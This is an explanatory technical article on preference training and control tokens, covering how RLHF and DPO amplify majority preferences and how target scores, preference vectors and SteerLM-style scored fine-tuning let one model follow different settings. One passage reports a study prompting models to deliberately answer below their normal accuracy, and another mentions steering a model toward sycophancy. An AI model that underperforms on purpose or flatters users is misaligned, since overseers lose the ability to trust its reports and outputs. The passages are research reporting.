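# Control tokens and prompts for aligning one language model to several preferences

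## How preference training fixes one compromise

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one. People may type the same question but want different answers. If they ask how a mortgage works, one person may want two sentences, while another wants the reasoning, an example and the exceptions.

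A control token is one way to let a single model serve both. It is a short marker in the input, such as "short" or "Helpfulness:5", from a set that the developers fix during training. They put each marker in front of training prompts whose answers have the matching property. The model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so it can learn different answer probabilities for different markers. After training, the user picks the marker. A hand-written prompt such as "answer briefly" states the preference in ordinary language instead. The setting is the value someone chooses with either a token or a prompt.

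Standard preference training pools the judgments of many people into one score and trains the model to score well. It has no separate input for a preference setting.

### From preference pairs to a reward

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model that has already learned from general text to predict example answers. Good examples are slow to write. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

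*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The SFT set held some 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yielded several preference pairs. The reward model took a prompt and an answer and produced a single number.

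To get from pairs to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

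The log odds of the choice equal the gap between the two rewards, so only the gap matters. When the gap is zero, labellers are equally likely to choose either answer, and when it is 2.2, about nine in ten choose the answer with the higher reward. Training sets the reward model's parameters to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other.

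### The objective and its optimum

A language model that chases reward without restraint drifts into text on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. The quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

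where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The best possible $\pi$ has a closed form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Hold the prompt fixed, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

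$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$.

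Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. They turn the formula around and write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry looks only at the difference, so the term drops out. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

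$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, making larger changes for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the method's advantages. Researchers disagree about whether the method matches RLHF in quality, but this matters little here because both have the same objective.

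### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose labellers compare a short and a detailed answer to one question, and 60% prefer the short one while 40% prefer the detailed one. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores the short answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. The Bradley-Terry model converts this gap back to 60%, so the rewards still preserve the split at this stage.

The next step nearly eliminates the answer the minority prefers. At the optimum, the odds of the short answer are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, which is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the model gives the short answer about 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, because its loss on these labels is smallest when $\beta$ times the difference in log ratios equals 0.405.

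Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers: both methods raise the labellers' shares to the power $1/\beta$ and multiply by the reference probabilities. They put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. With even reference odds, the majority's answer then comes out this often:

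| Labellers who prefer it | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly. The trained model matches the share of labellers who prefer each answer only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability.

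Real reference models are seldom indifferent between two answers, though assuming so is convenient. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that the reference model very often gave one of the two nearly all the probability. They suspect differences in length are the cause, because an answer's probability is a product with one factor per token and shrinks as the answer grows. The 60/40 example therefore works better if "short" and "detailed" each stand for a whole class of answers. Even then, if the reference model favours detailed answers nine to one, the odds of 58 to 1 for a short answer fall to about 6.4 to 1, and a short answer appears 86.5% of the time. Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, which weakens the effect by an amount the formula does not give.

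The way developers combine labels can have the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one contractor to save money, so a 60/40 split could appear in their reward model's training data only across many similar prompts. Other teams collect several labels per pair and keep the majority's choice. With three labellers drawn at random from the 60/40 population, the majority prefers the short answer 64.8% of the time. The fitted gap rises to 0.61, and the odds at $\beta = 0.1$ rise from 58 to about 450.

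### What kind of compromise

The formula allows two different failures, because the result can lie between the groups' preferences or follow the majority's. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves a hypothetical average user and leaves everyone partly satisfied. She also gives an example in which preferences split 60/40 between direct answers and answers with caveats, and the majority gets its way.

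Adding a medium-length answer produces the first outcome. Suppose 40% of labellers rank the answers short, medium, detailed, and another 40% rank them in the reverse order. The remaining 20% put medium first and split evenly on the other two. Labellers then prefer medium to each alternative by 60% to 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, the trained model produces the medium answer about 97% of the time, although only 20% of labellers ranked it first. With only two answers, the model serves 60% of people very well and the other 40% hardly at all.

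Preference training also discards how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating another. Their example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the few who needed the information.

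This matters only if labellers really want different things. Slocum and colleagues mention a disagreement rate of 37% in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, but acknowledge that much of it may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority preference is useful because it cancels mistakes, as a vote would. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this label noise from preference ambiguity, where several answers are valid under different intentions.

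Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to distinguish real disagreement from labelling error. They examined the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found opposed preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs, after setting aside pairs where no labeller had more than a slight preference. They read samples by hand and traced most disagreements to taste or to vague prompts. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the diverging MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the labellers split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides were rarer, at 11% and 15%, but still far too common to dismiss as accidental clicks. Standard reward models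 trained on these data scored the disputed pairs about as decisively as the agreed ones, even when the training set included every individual label.

### What is fixed, and what a setting changes

Nothing in the mathematics above requires one answer for everybody. The reward, the optimum and the DPO loss all depend on the prompt $x$, and the derivation treats each prompt separately. A prompt with a control token in front is simply another prompt. Write $s$ for the setting, and the optimum becomes

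$$\pi^*(y \mid x, s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,s,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose each label from the 60/40 population comes with a note of what the labeller wanted. Developers put "short" in front of the prompt for the first group's labels and "detailed" for the second's. If 5% of the labels in each group point the wrong way through carelessness, the reward gap under "short" is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ in favour of the short answer, and under "detailed" it is equally large in favour of the detailed answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ and even reference odds, the model gives each group the answer it prefers practically every time, because the exponent that previously suppressed the minority's preference now suppresses only the effect of the mistaken labels.

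If the developers have no such note and attach the two tokens at random, the labels under each token split 60 to 40, as before, and the optimum gives the short answer 98% of the time whichever token the user picks. The two cases use the same loss but differ in whether the data record which preference each label expressed.

Ordinary preference data do not record who labelled each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but never reaches the reward model, and their plainest example is the labeller's identity. *BA-DPO* (2026), which corrects for the biases of individual labellers, notes that earlier correction methods did not do this because their datasets did not identify labellers. The purpose of the comparison can also be missing. In one part of HH-RLHF, labellers chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less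 harmful one. When developers merge the parts to train a single reward model, the same kind of answer is preferred in one part and rejected in the other, and the model receives no information that explains the difference.

How often two purposes clash depends on the attributes involved, meaning the properties of an answer that someone can score. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) counted the clashes in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored the same answers on several attributes. Excluding ties on either attribute, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in 2.7% of pairs. For helpfulness and concision, the figure was 77.4%. Leaving the purpose off a label does little harm in the first case, but in the second it gives the trained model contradictory instructions.

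The model can still follow preferences that users state in the prompt. If a prompt asks for two paragraphs at most, the request is part of $x$, and labellers can reward answers that respect it. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT obeyed such explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, the model it started from. The fixed compromise therefore applies to whatever the prompt doesn't specify.

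Developers settle part of that compromise through their instructions to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the result. They wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. They also proposed combining RLHF with control codes, an older name for control tokens.

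Recording the purpose of a label does not fully separate one preference from another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that ratings reward features other than the one being judged, such as agreement with the user or a confident tone. A pair marked "helpfulness" may also reflect some of those preferences.

Another response to the 60/40 problem is to train the model to give each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into one term that keeps the model close to the reference and another that rewards variety. With the variety term at full strength and a reference model that gives both kinds of answer equally often, the trained model would give short answers 60% of the time and detailed ones 40%. In their experiments, quality dropped before the variety term reached full strength, and a middle value worked best. Proportional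 answers make sense for questions of public opinion, but someone who always wants detail would still get it only 40% of the time, by chance.

### Measuring a range of compromises

A model that accepts settings produces a range of behaviours, and comparing ranges takes some vocabulary from multi-objective optimisation. Suppose a model scores as follows, from 0 to 1, on completeness and conciseness under four settings:

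| Setting | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting B beats D on both attributes, so no one who cares about these two has a reason to choose D. A, B and C form the Pareto front of this small set, the settings from which neither attribute can improve without the other getting worse.

A preference vector specifies where on the front a user wants to be. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, define it as a list of non-negative weights, one per attribute, that sum to one. They write each weight into the prompt after a marker for its attribute. In the simplest reading, the vector selects the setting with the highest weighted sum. Weights of 0.7 on completeness and 0.3 on conciseness give A a total of 0.69, B 0.67 and C 0.48, so they select A. Equal weights select B, at 0.65, and weights of 0.2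 and 0.8 select C, at 0.78. Standard RLHF, as He and colleagues describe it, trains a model on a single average preference that the developer chose. In the example, the developer might ship a model fixed at B, even though some users wanted A or C.

Hypervolume summarizes a set of trade-offs in one number. It measures the region of scores, starting from a reference point (here zero on both attributes), that at least one setting equals or exceeds. With two attributes, this region is a union of rectangles. Setting A covers $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. B adds the strip above it, $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, and C adds $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, for a total of 0.55. D lies inside B's rectangle and adds nothing. The model fixed at B would score 0.42.

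The hypervolume depends on the reference point. Moving that point to 0.2 on completeness and 0.1 on conciseness lowers the same front's hypervolume from 0.55 to 0.30, so results from two studies are comparable only if both used the same attributes, scales and reference point. The hypervolume also doesn't depend on which setting produced which scores. Swapping the labels on A and C would leave it unchanged, even though a request for brevity would then bring the longest answers and a request for completeness the shortest.

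## What a control token can say

Developers have trained models on control signals of five main kinds:

| Kind | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Horror" | Text like the training text that carried this label |
| Good/bad label | "good" | Text that scored above a threshold |
| Target score | "Harmlessness:4" | A stated level of one attribute |
| Preference vector | "80% harmless, 20% helpful" | The best total under these weights |
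| Free text | "Explain it to a ten-year-old" | Whatever the words describe |

Hand-written prompts use free text, but they are not always easy to distinguish from control tokens, since "Be 80% harmless" is an English sentence with a number in it. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead distinguishes explicit from implicit conditions. A user who asks for a humorous tone sets an explicit condition. Inoffensive language is an implicit condition, which answers should meet even if nobody asks for it. A control token can express both kinds, because a developer can insert it without involving the user.

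### Codes from the source of the text

Researchers had conditioned text generators on attributes before 2019, but Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did so with what was then a very large language model. It had 1.63 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they trained it for about two weeks on 140 GB of text. They took most of the codes from the places where they had found the text. Amazon reviews got "Reviews", Project Gutenberg got "Books", and a Reddit forum for scary stories got "Horror". They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the front of each, so the code was always in view. The model then learned the probability of every token $x_i$ given the tokens before it and the code $c$:

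$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

The training is ordinary next-token prediction with a control token added to the context. After training, the model continued the opening words "A knife" with a scream when the token was "Horror" and with a satisfied customer's review when it was "Reviews".

"Reviews" could also take a second code, a rating from 1.0 to 5.0. With 1.0, the model complained about a flimsy phone case. The rating describes the reviewer's opinion of the product, so 1.0 calls for a hostile review, not a badly written one.

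For one large web collection, the code was each page's full web address, so users could invent addresses of their own. Keskar and colleagues wrote one for a CNN story about a US president meeting the British prime minister and changed only the year. The model produced Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

They also used the model to find which source's control code made a given sentence most probable. For a sentence about being sued for unpaid rent, these were the codes for forums on legal advice and personal finance. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the ranking, and a forum on conspiracies dropped out of the top three. A user who picks a category code therefore gets all the habits of its source, including its punctuation. Keskar and colleagues illustrated the control with sample texts and did not count how often the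 model followed its code.

### Good and bad segments

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used control tokens to label text as good or bad rather than by its source. They scored every segment of the training text (a sentence or a line of code) automatically, then put a "good" marker before segments that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They trained the model on all the text and gave it the "good" marker at inference. The model could therefore learn grammar and facts from offensive text without learning to produce such text by default. Marking each segment worked much better than marking whole documents. This is plausible because a long document may contain one insult among hundreds of harmless sentences.

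The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and following the style guide for the Python programming language. Samples from a normally trained model had an average toxicity of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1, while samples from a model trained with the markers averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the samples, so the test could not detect toxic language that the classifier misses.

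Discarding the low-scoring documents was a strong alternative, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method in the comparison. Introducing the markers late also gave worse results. For personal information, where lower is again better, the score was 0.0013 with markers from the beginning, 0.0018 with markers in only the second half of training, and 0.0023 with markers in about the last tenth. The "good" marker does not guarantee good text. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that provoke bad text, and the scores kept rising over ten rounds, though more slowly than for a normally trained model.

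The model also learned to predict the markers themselves, because they were in the training text. During generation, it could write "bad" after a sentence and then continue with text to match. To prevent this, the toxicity and personal information experiments in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) set the probability of both markers to zero during sampling.

A two-way label is crude because it gives a sentence that barely reaches the threshold the same marker as a perfectly innocuous one. With only a single label, users also cannot ask for more of one attribute at the expense of another.

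### Metadata as a training aid

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, again used the source of the text as a label, mainly to make pretraining more efficient. Their method, MeCo, puts a line with the web domain before each document for the first 90% of training and uses plain documents for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmark tasks, against 55.7 with standard training. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run per experiment, though they judged the variation between runs to be small.

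The plain final stage matters because a model given domains throughout training averaged only 50.3 when used without one. Developers of any control token face the same problem, because many users will never choose a setting.

The domains also worked as a control signal. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable domain for each task, such as a fact-quiz site, and the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model gained 0.1. The choice of domain made more difference on a test of common-sense questions without worked examples. The model scored 54.7 with no domain, 60.9 with a real trivia site's domain, and 53.6 with the domain of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

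Replacing each domain with a random string left the average unchanged at 56.7. So to make training more efficient, a label only has to show which documents belong together. But steering with an invented domain presumably requires readable parts, such as "fact" and "quiz", that appear elsewhere in the model's training data.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated from formal grammars and found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt. They caught up only when the prompt was longer. If a label always supplies the type during training, the model gets less practice at inferring it.

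### Targets and weights

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest under the roof, and a reward model gives four possible answers these scores from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral: "Call a pest controller." | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Vague: general remarks about wasps and caution | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Careful: when a spray is safe, how to use it, when to get help | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
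| Reckless: strong insecticide from a ladder, no warnings | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |

The target score "Harmlessness:4" sets a level for one attribute, regardless of the effect on the others. The vague and careful answers meet it equally well, but the referral doesn't, because its harmlessness score is above 4. The preference vector "80% harmless, 20% helpful" sounds similar but selects the referral, which has the highest weighted total, so no answer satisfies both settings.

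Adding "Helpfulness:4" to the target would single out the careful answer. If the user doesn't specify helpfulness, a model trained on scored answers defaults to whatever level was usual among training answers that scored 4 on harmlessness. Exact levels can also exclude good answers. A correct reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" would presumably score 5 on harmlessness, so it fails a literal "Harmlessness:4". Most people who choose 4 probably mean "at least 4", but a model trained on exact scores learns to match the exact level.

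Targets can also be impossible to meet. No answer in the table scores 5 on both attributes, and if a user requests 5 and 5, it is unclear which attribute to give up. Weights avoid this problem because they always produce a ranking. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that methods with target scores, such as SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context, assume that developers know the range of each reward. The paper's own method, MAESTRO, puts the percentages into the prompt and trains on the weighted sum of the rewards.

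A weighted sum also depends on the scale of each reward. If the helpfulness scores ran from 10 to 50 instead of 1 to 5, the same 80% and 20% would give the referral 6.0, the careful answer 11.2 and the reckless one 11.6. The most dangerous answer would now score highest, even though the user had asked for the same thing. "80% harmless" has a definite meaning only once the developers have put the rewards on comparable scales.

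Weights also cannot select every compromise. Suppose the careful answer scored 3 on both attributes. None of the other three would match or beat it on both, so it would lie on the Pareto front. But for any weights, it would total 3, while either the referral or the reckless answer would total at least 3.28, so weights would always favour a more extreme answer. A user who wants a moderate answer could ask for it with the targets 3 and 3.

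### How the signal enters

A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training. One way to add a control signal is to add a new token with its own embedding. *Aligning language models with human preferences* describes adding "good" and "bad" tokens to models that had already finished pretraining. Their embeddings start at the average of all the others plus a little random noise, so the two tokens are nearly identical at first, and their meanings come from the training examples that follow them.

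Control tokens offer only a fixed set of settings. If developers train separate tokens for helpfulness levels 1 to 5, there is no token for 4.5, and nothing in the design places 4 between 3 and 5. Topics are limited in the same way. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used CTRL as a baseline for seven topics, but CTRL had matching control codes for only five and lacked codes for military matters and space.

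Adding new codes requires further training, but not necessarily training from scratch. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) adapted the already trained CTRL model to codes for generating arguments and let a code span several tokens. The first argument generated after a code was usually a very short phrase, because the model continued the code as if it were the beginning of a sentence.

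When the signals are part of pretraining, developers who later want to steer along another axis must restart the whole process. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this pre-committing in *Steerable by Design*. They tried to avoid it by giving their larger model 844 signals, derived from features that another language model had learned, and feeding them in through a channel separate from the text. Each signal can be positive, negative or absent, so developers can ask for a property, ask for its opposite or leave it open.

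Digits in the prompt are more flexible than dedicated control tokens. The model already has embeddings for them, and a user can type 4.5 even if the training data held only whole numbers. The model may then produce something between a 4 and a 5, though it wasn't trained to. If a user requests a 9 on a scale that ended at 5, the model has to extrapolate entirely beyond its training range.

A text prefix also gives users flexibility in which attributes they request. Words such as "formal" or "funny" appear in the pretraining data, so the model may respond to them without any special training, much as CTRL and MeCo responded to invented web addresses. Lee and colleagues write their weights as a text prefix, followed by a description of each objective, so users can state percentages that never occurred in training. The prompt can also name an attribute that played no part in the training, but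 the model has not learned from any reward how to trade that attribute against the others.

### Whether models read the numbers

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that language models are poor at judging quantities, so developers should keep target scores out of the prompt. They build a library of about ten utility functions, each of which combines an answer's reward scores into a single value differently. A function may be non-linear, so it can favour balanced answers that a weighted sum would pass over. For each training answer, they find the function under which it ranks highest relative to the other answers, and put that function's index in the prompt. The index only names the function, so the model doesn't need to know that 8 is more than 7. Users who state a preference vector get the function that best matches it, so two slightly different vectors can lead to the same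 function.

In a blind comparison with Rewards-in-Context, raters chose the UC-MOA answer in 46 of 60 votes. The votes came from 12 people judging five prompts, and the significance test treated all 60 as independent. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the model followed its index, in a case study of one of the ten functions. The requested function had the highest average value, 0.68, while the others lay between 0.49 and 0.58. This shows that the model could learn an index, but not that it would have failed with digits. UC-MOA differs from Rewards-in-Context in its utility functions as well as its notation, and no experiment changes only the notation.

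Two papers give more direct evidence that models handle requested levels badly without training for it. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) prompted models to answer reasoning questions at a given fraction of their normal accuracy. An open model with 4 billion parameters missed the requested level by 47.1 percentage points on average, and Claude missed it by 23.8. A control built with SFT and then calibrated missed by 1.9, though that figure covers only requests for 80% and 60% of normal accuracy. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) asked for texts at one of five levels of difficulty. With a single prompt, 68% to 79% of the texts fell outside the requested band, although their length was roughly right. A program that measured each text and sent it back for editing reached the band in at least 92.5%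 of cases, usually after one or two rounds.

These models had never been trained on the scale, so their failures don't show whether a model can learn to read "Helpfulness:4". They suggest that the number has no fixed meaning until someone ties it to measured answers. *Persona Dosing* (2026) makes the same point about a technique that shifts a model's internal activations instead of changing its prompt. To reach a score of 40 for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, Llama needed a shift of strength 0.38 and Qwen needed 1.11. After further training of Qwen, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

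## Supervised training on scored responses

Developers can use ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach a model which answers match which target scores. They score a large set of answers, write each answer's scores in front of it, and train the model to predict the answer.

### Tokens for ranks

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a single reward. It samples text from GPT-2, scores it, sorts it by reward and divides the sorted pool into five equal parts, each with its own token. The model learns to predict each text when given its token, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. *Quark* then samples new text under the top token, adds it to the pool, sorts again and repeats the training.

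One experiment used prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. With 25 continuations per prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5%. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, reached 4.4% and produced slightly less fluent text. The same toxicity classifier provided both the reward and the test scores. When people compared the two methods on these prompts, they picked each method as less toxic equally often.

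Quark's tokens indicate a rank within the pool, so their meaning shifts during training. A text in the best fifth in the first round may drop to the second fifth once better texts are added. This shift did no harm because Lu and colleagues used only the top token after training. Users who want to choose among levels need labels with a stable meaning.

### SteerLM

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used fixed scales for seven attributes: quality, toxicity, humor, creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness. The human ratings came from Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations written and rated by volunteers. Dong and colleagues converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9.

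They first trained an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes the scores as text. They then ran it over their whole corpus, including 910 examples about the model's identity and HH-RLHF, whose 348,600 conversations have preference labels but no attribute ratings. The predictor's scores also replaced the original human scores, because some volunteers rate more strictly than others and some make mistakes.

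For the third step, they trained a fresh copy of the base model with the order reversed, so that the scores come before the answer. With an invented question, one training example for each model looks like this:

| Model | Reads | Learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute predictor | "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" and the answer "Let it harden, scrape it off, then iron the spot through paper." | `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:1,violence:0,helpfulness:7,not_appropriate:0` |
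| Answering model | The same question, then the same string of scores | "Let it harden, scrape it off, then iron the spot through paper." |

In a longer conversation, each answer has its own string. The answering model trains on poor answers as well as good ones, since a low score before a poor answer labels it as poor.

In the fourth step, Dong and colleagues generated more training data. They listed the score combinations that occurred in the corpus, kept those with quality 9, and sampled answers from the model conditioned on each one. The predictor scored these answers, and the model trained on each answer with its predicted scores. If the target quality was 9 but the predictor gave the answer a 6, the training label was 6.

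They applied the method to a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and to Llama 2 13B. For the comparison below, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 prompts, and the results are shown as percentages of ChatGPT 3.5's score.

| Model | Preference training | Score | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 43B | Scored SFT | 104.2 | 1,906 |
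| SteerLM 13B | Scored SFT | 102.6 | 1,719 |
| Guanaco 65B | SFT on the best answers | 102.4 | 1,648 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | RLHF | 100.0 | 1,193 |
| Open Assistant 30B | RLHF | 94.2 | 1,219 |
| Open Assistant 30B | SFT | 93.2 | 1,280 |

The three highest-scoring models also wrote the longest answers, and GPT-4 is known to rate longer answers higher. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers from SteerLM 43B, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco also put SteerLM first, but the confidence intervals of the three ratings overlapped widely. The models also differ in size, base model and training data, so the table can't show whether scored SFT is better than reinforcement learning.

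Dong and colleagues' own ablation is more informative, because it keeps the 43B base model fixed. Plain SFT on all of Open Assistant scored 79.7. Adding the human scores to the same answers raised this to 96.2, by far the largest gain. Extra training on 3,400 top-rated answers raised it to 98.1, replacing human scores with predicted ones raised it to 102.7, and adding the other datasets raised it to 103.7. The fourth step then added only 0.5. NVIDIA's developer tutorial, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, omits that step for simplicity.

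The settings also changed the answers in the requested direction. On 100 prompts written to provoke harmful replies, an independent classifier rated average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.063 when the setting was 0, then 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 at settings of 3, 6 and 9. Even the highest setting therefore produced fairly mild text on average. Humor changed more abruptly in the one joke request tested. The model told a joke at a setting of 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

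Dong and colleagues estimate that ratings for SteerLM cost about a tenth as much as preference data for RLHF, because comparing four to nine answers per prompt takes 6 to 36 pairwise judgments. The estimate probably overstates the saving, since InstructGPT's contractors ranked all the answers to a prompt at once.

### What the training can teach

Write $s(x,y)$ for the scores of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The loss is that of ordinary SFT with the scores added to the context:

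$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, s(x,y), y_{<t}\big)\right].$$

Take all training examples that share a prompt $x$ and scores $s$, and let $p(y \mid x,s)$ be the share of each answer among them. The average loss on this group is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x,s)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,s) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data. The KL term is zero when the model reproduces the shares exactly and positive otherwise, so the ideal model is $p(y \mid x,s)$ itself. Bayes' rule then gives

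$$\pi^*(y \mid x,s) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(s \mid x,y)}{p(s \mid x)}.$$

The ideal model follows the data distribution, with each answer reweighted by the probability $p(s \mid x,y)$ that it receives the requested scores. If the scorer is deterministic, this probability is 1 or 0, and the model produces only the training answers with exactly those scores, in their original proportions.

Suppose the training data contain 100 answers to the question about the wasps' nest: 50 vague, 30 referrals, 15 careful and 5 reckless. Only the vague and careful answers meet "Harmlessness:4", so the ideal model, given that condition alone, gives a vague answer 50 times out of 65, or 77% of the time.

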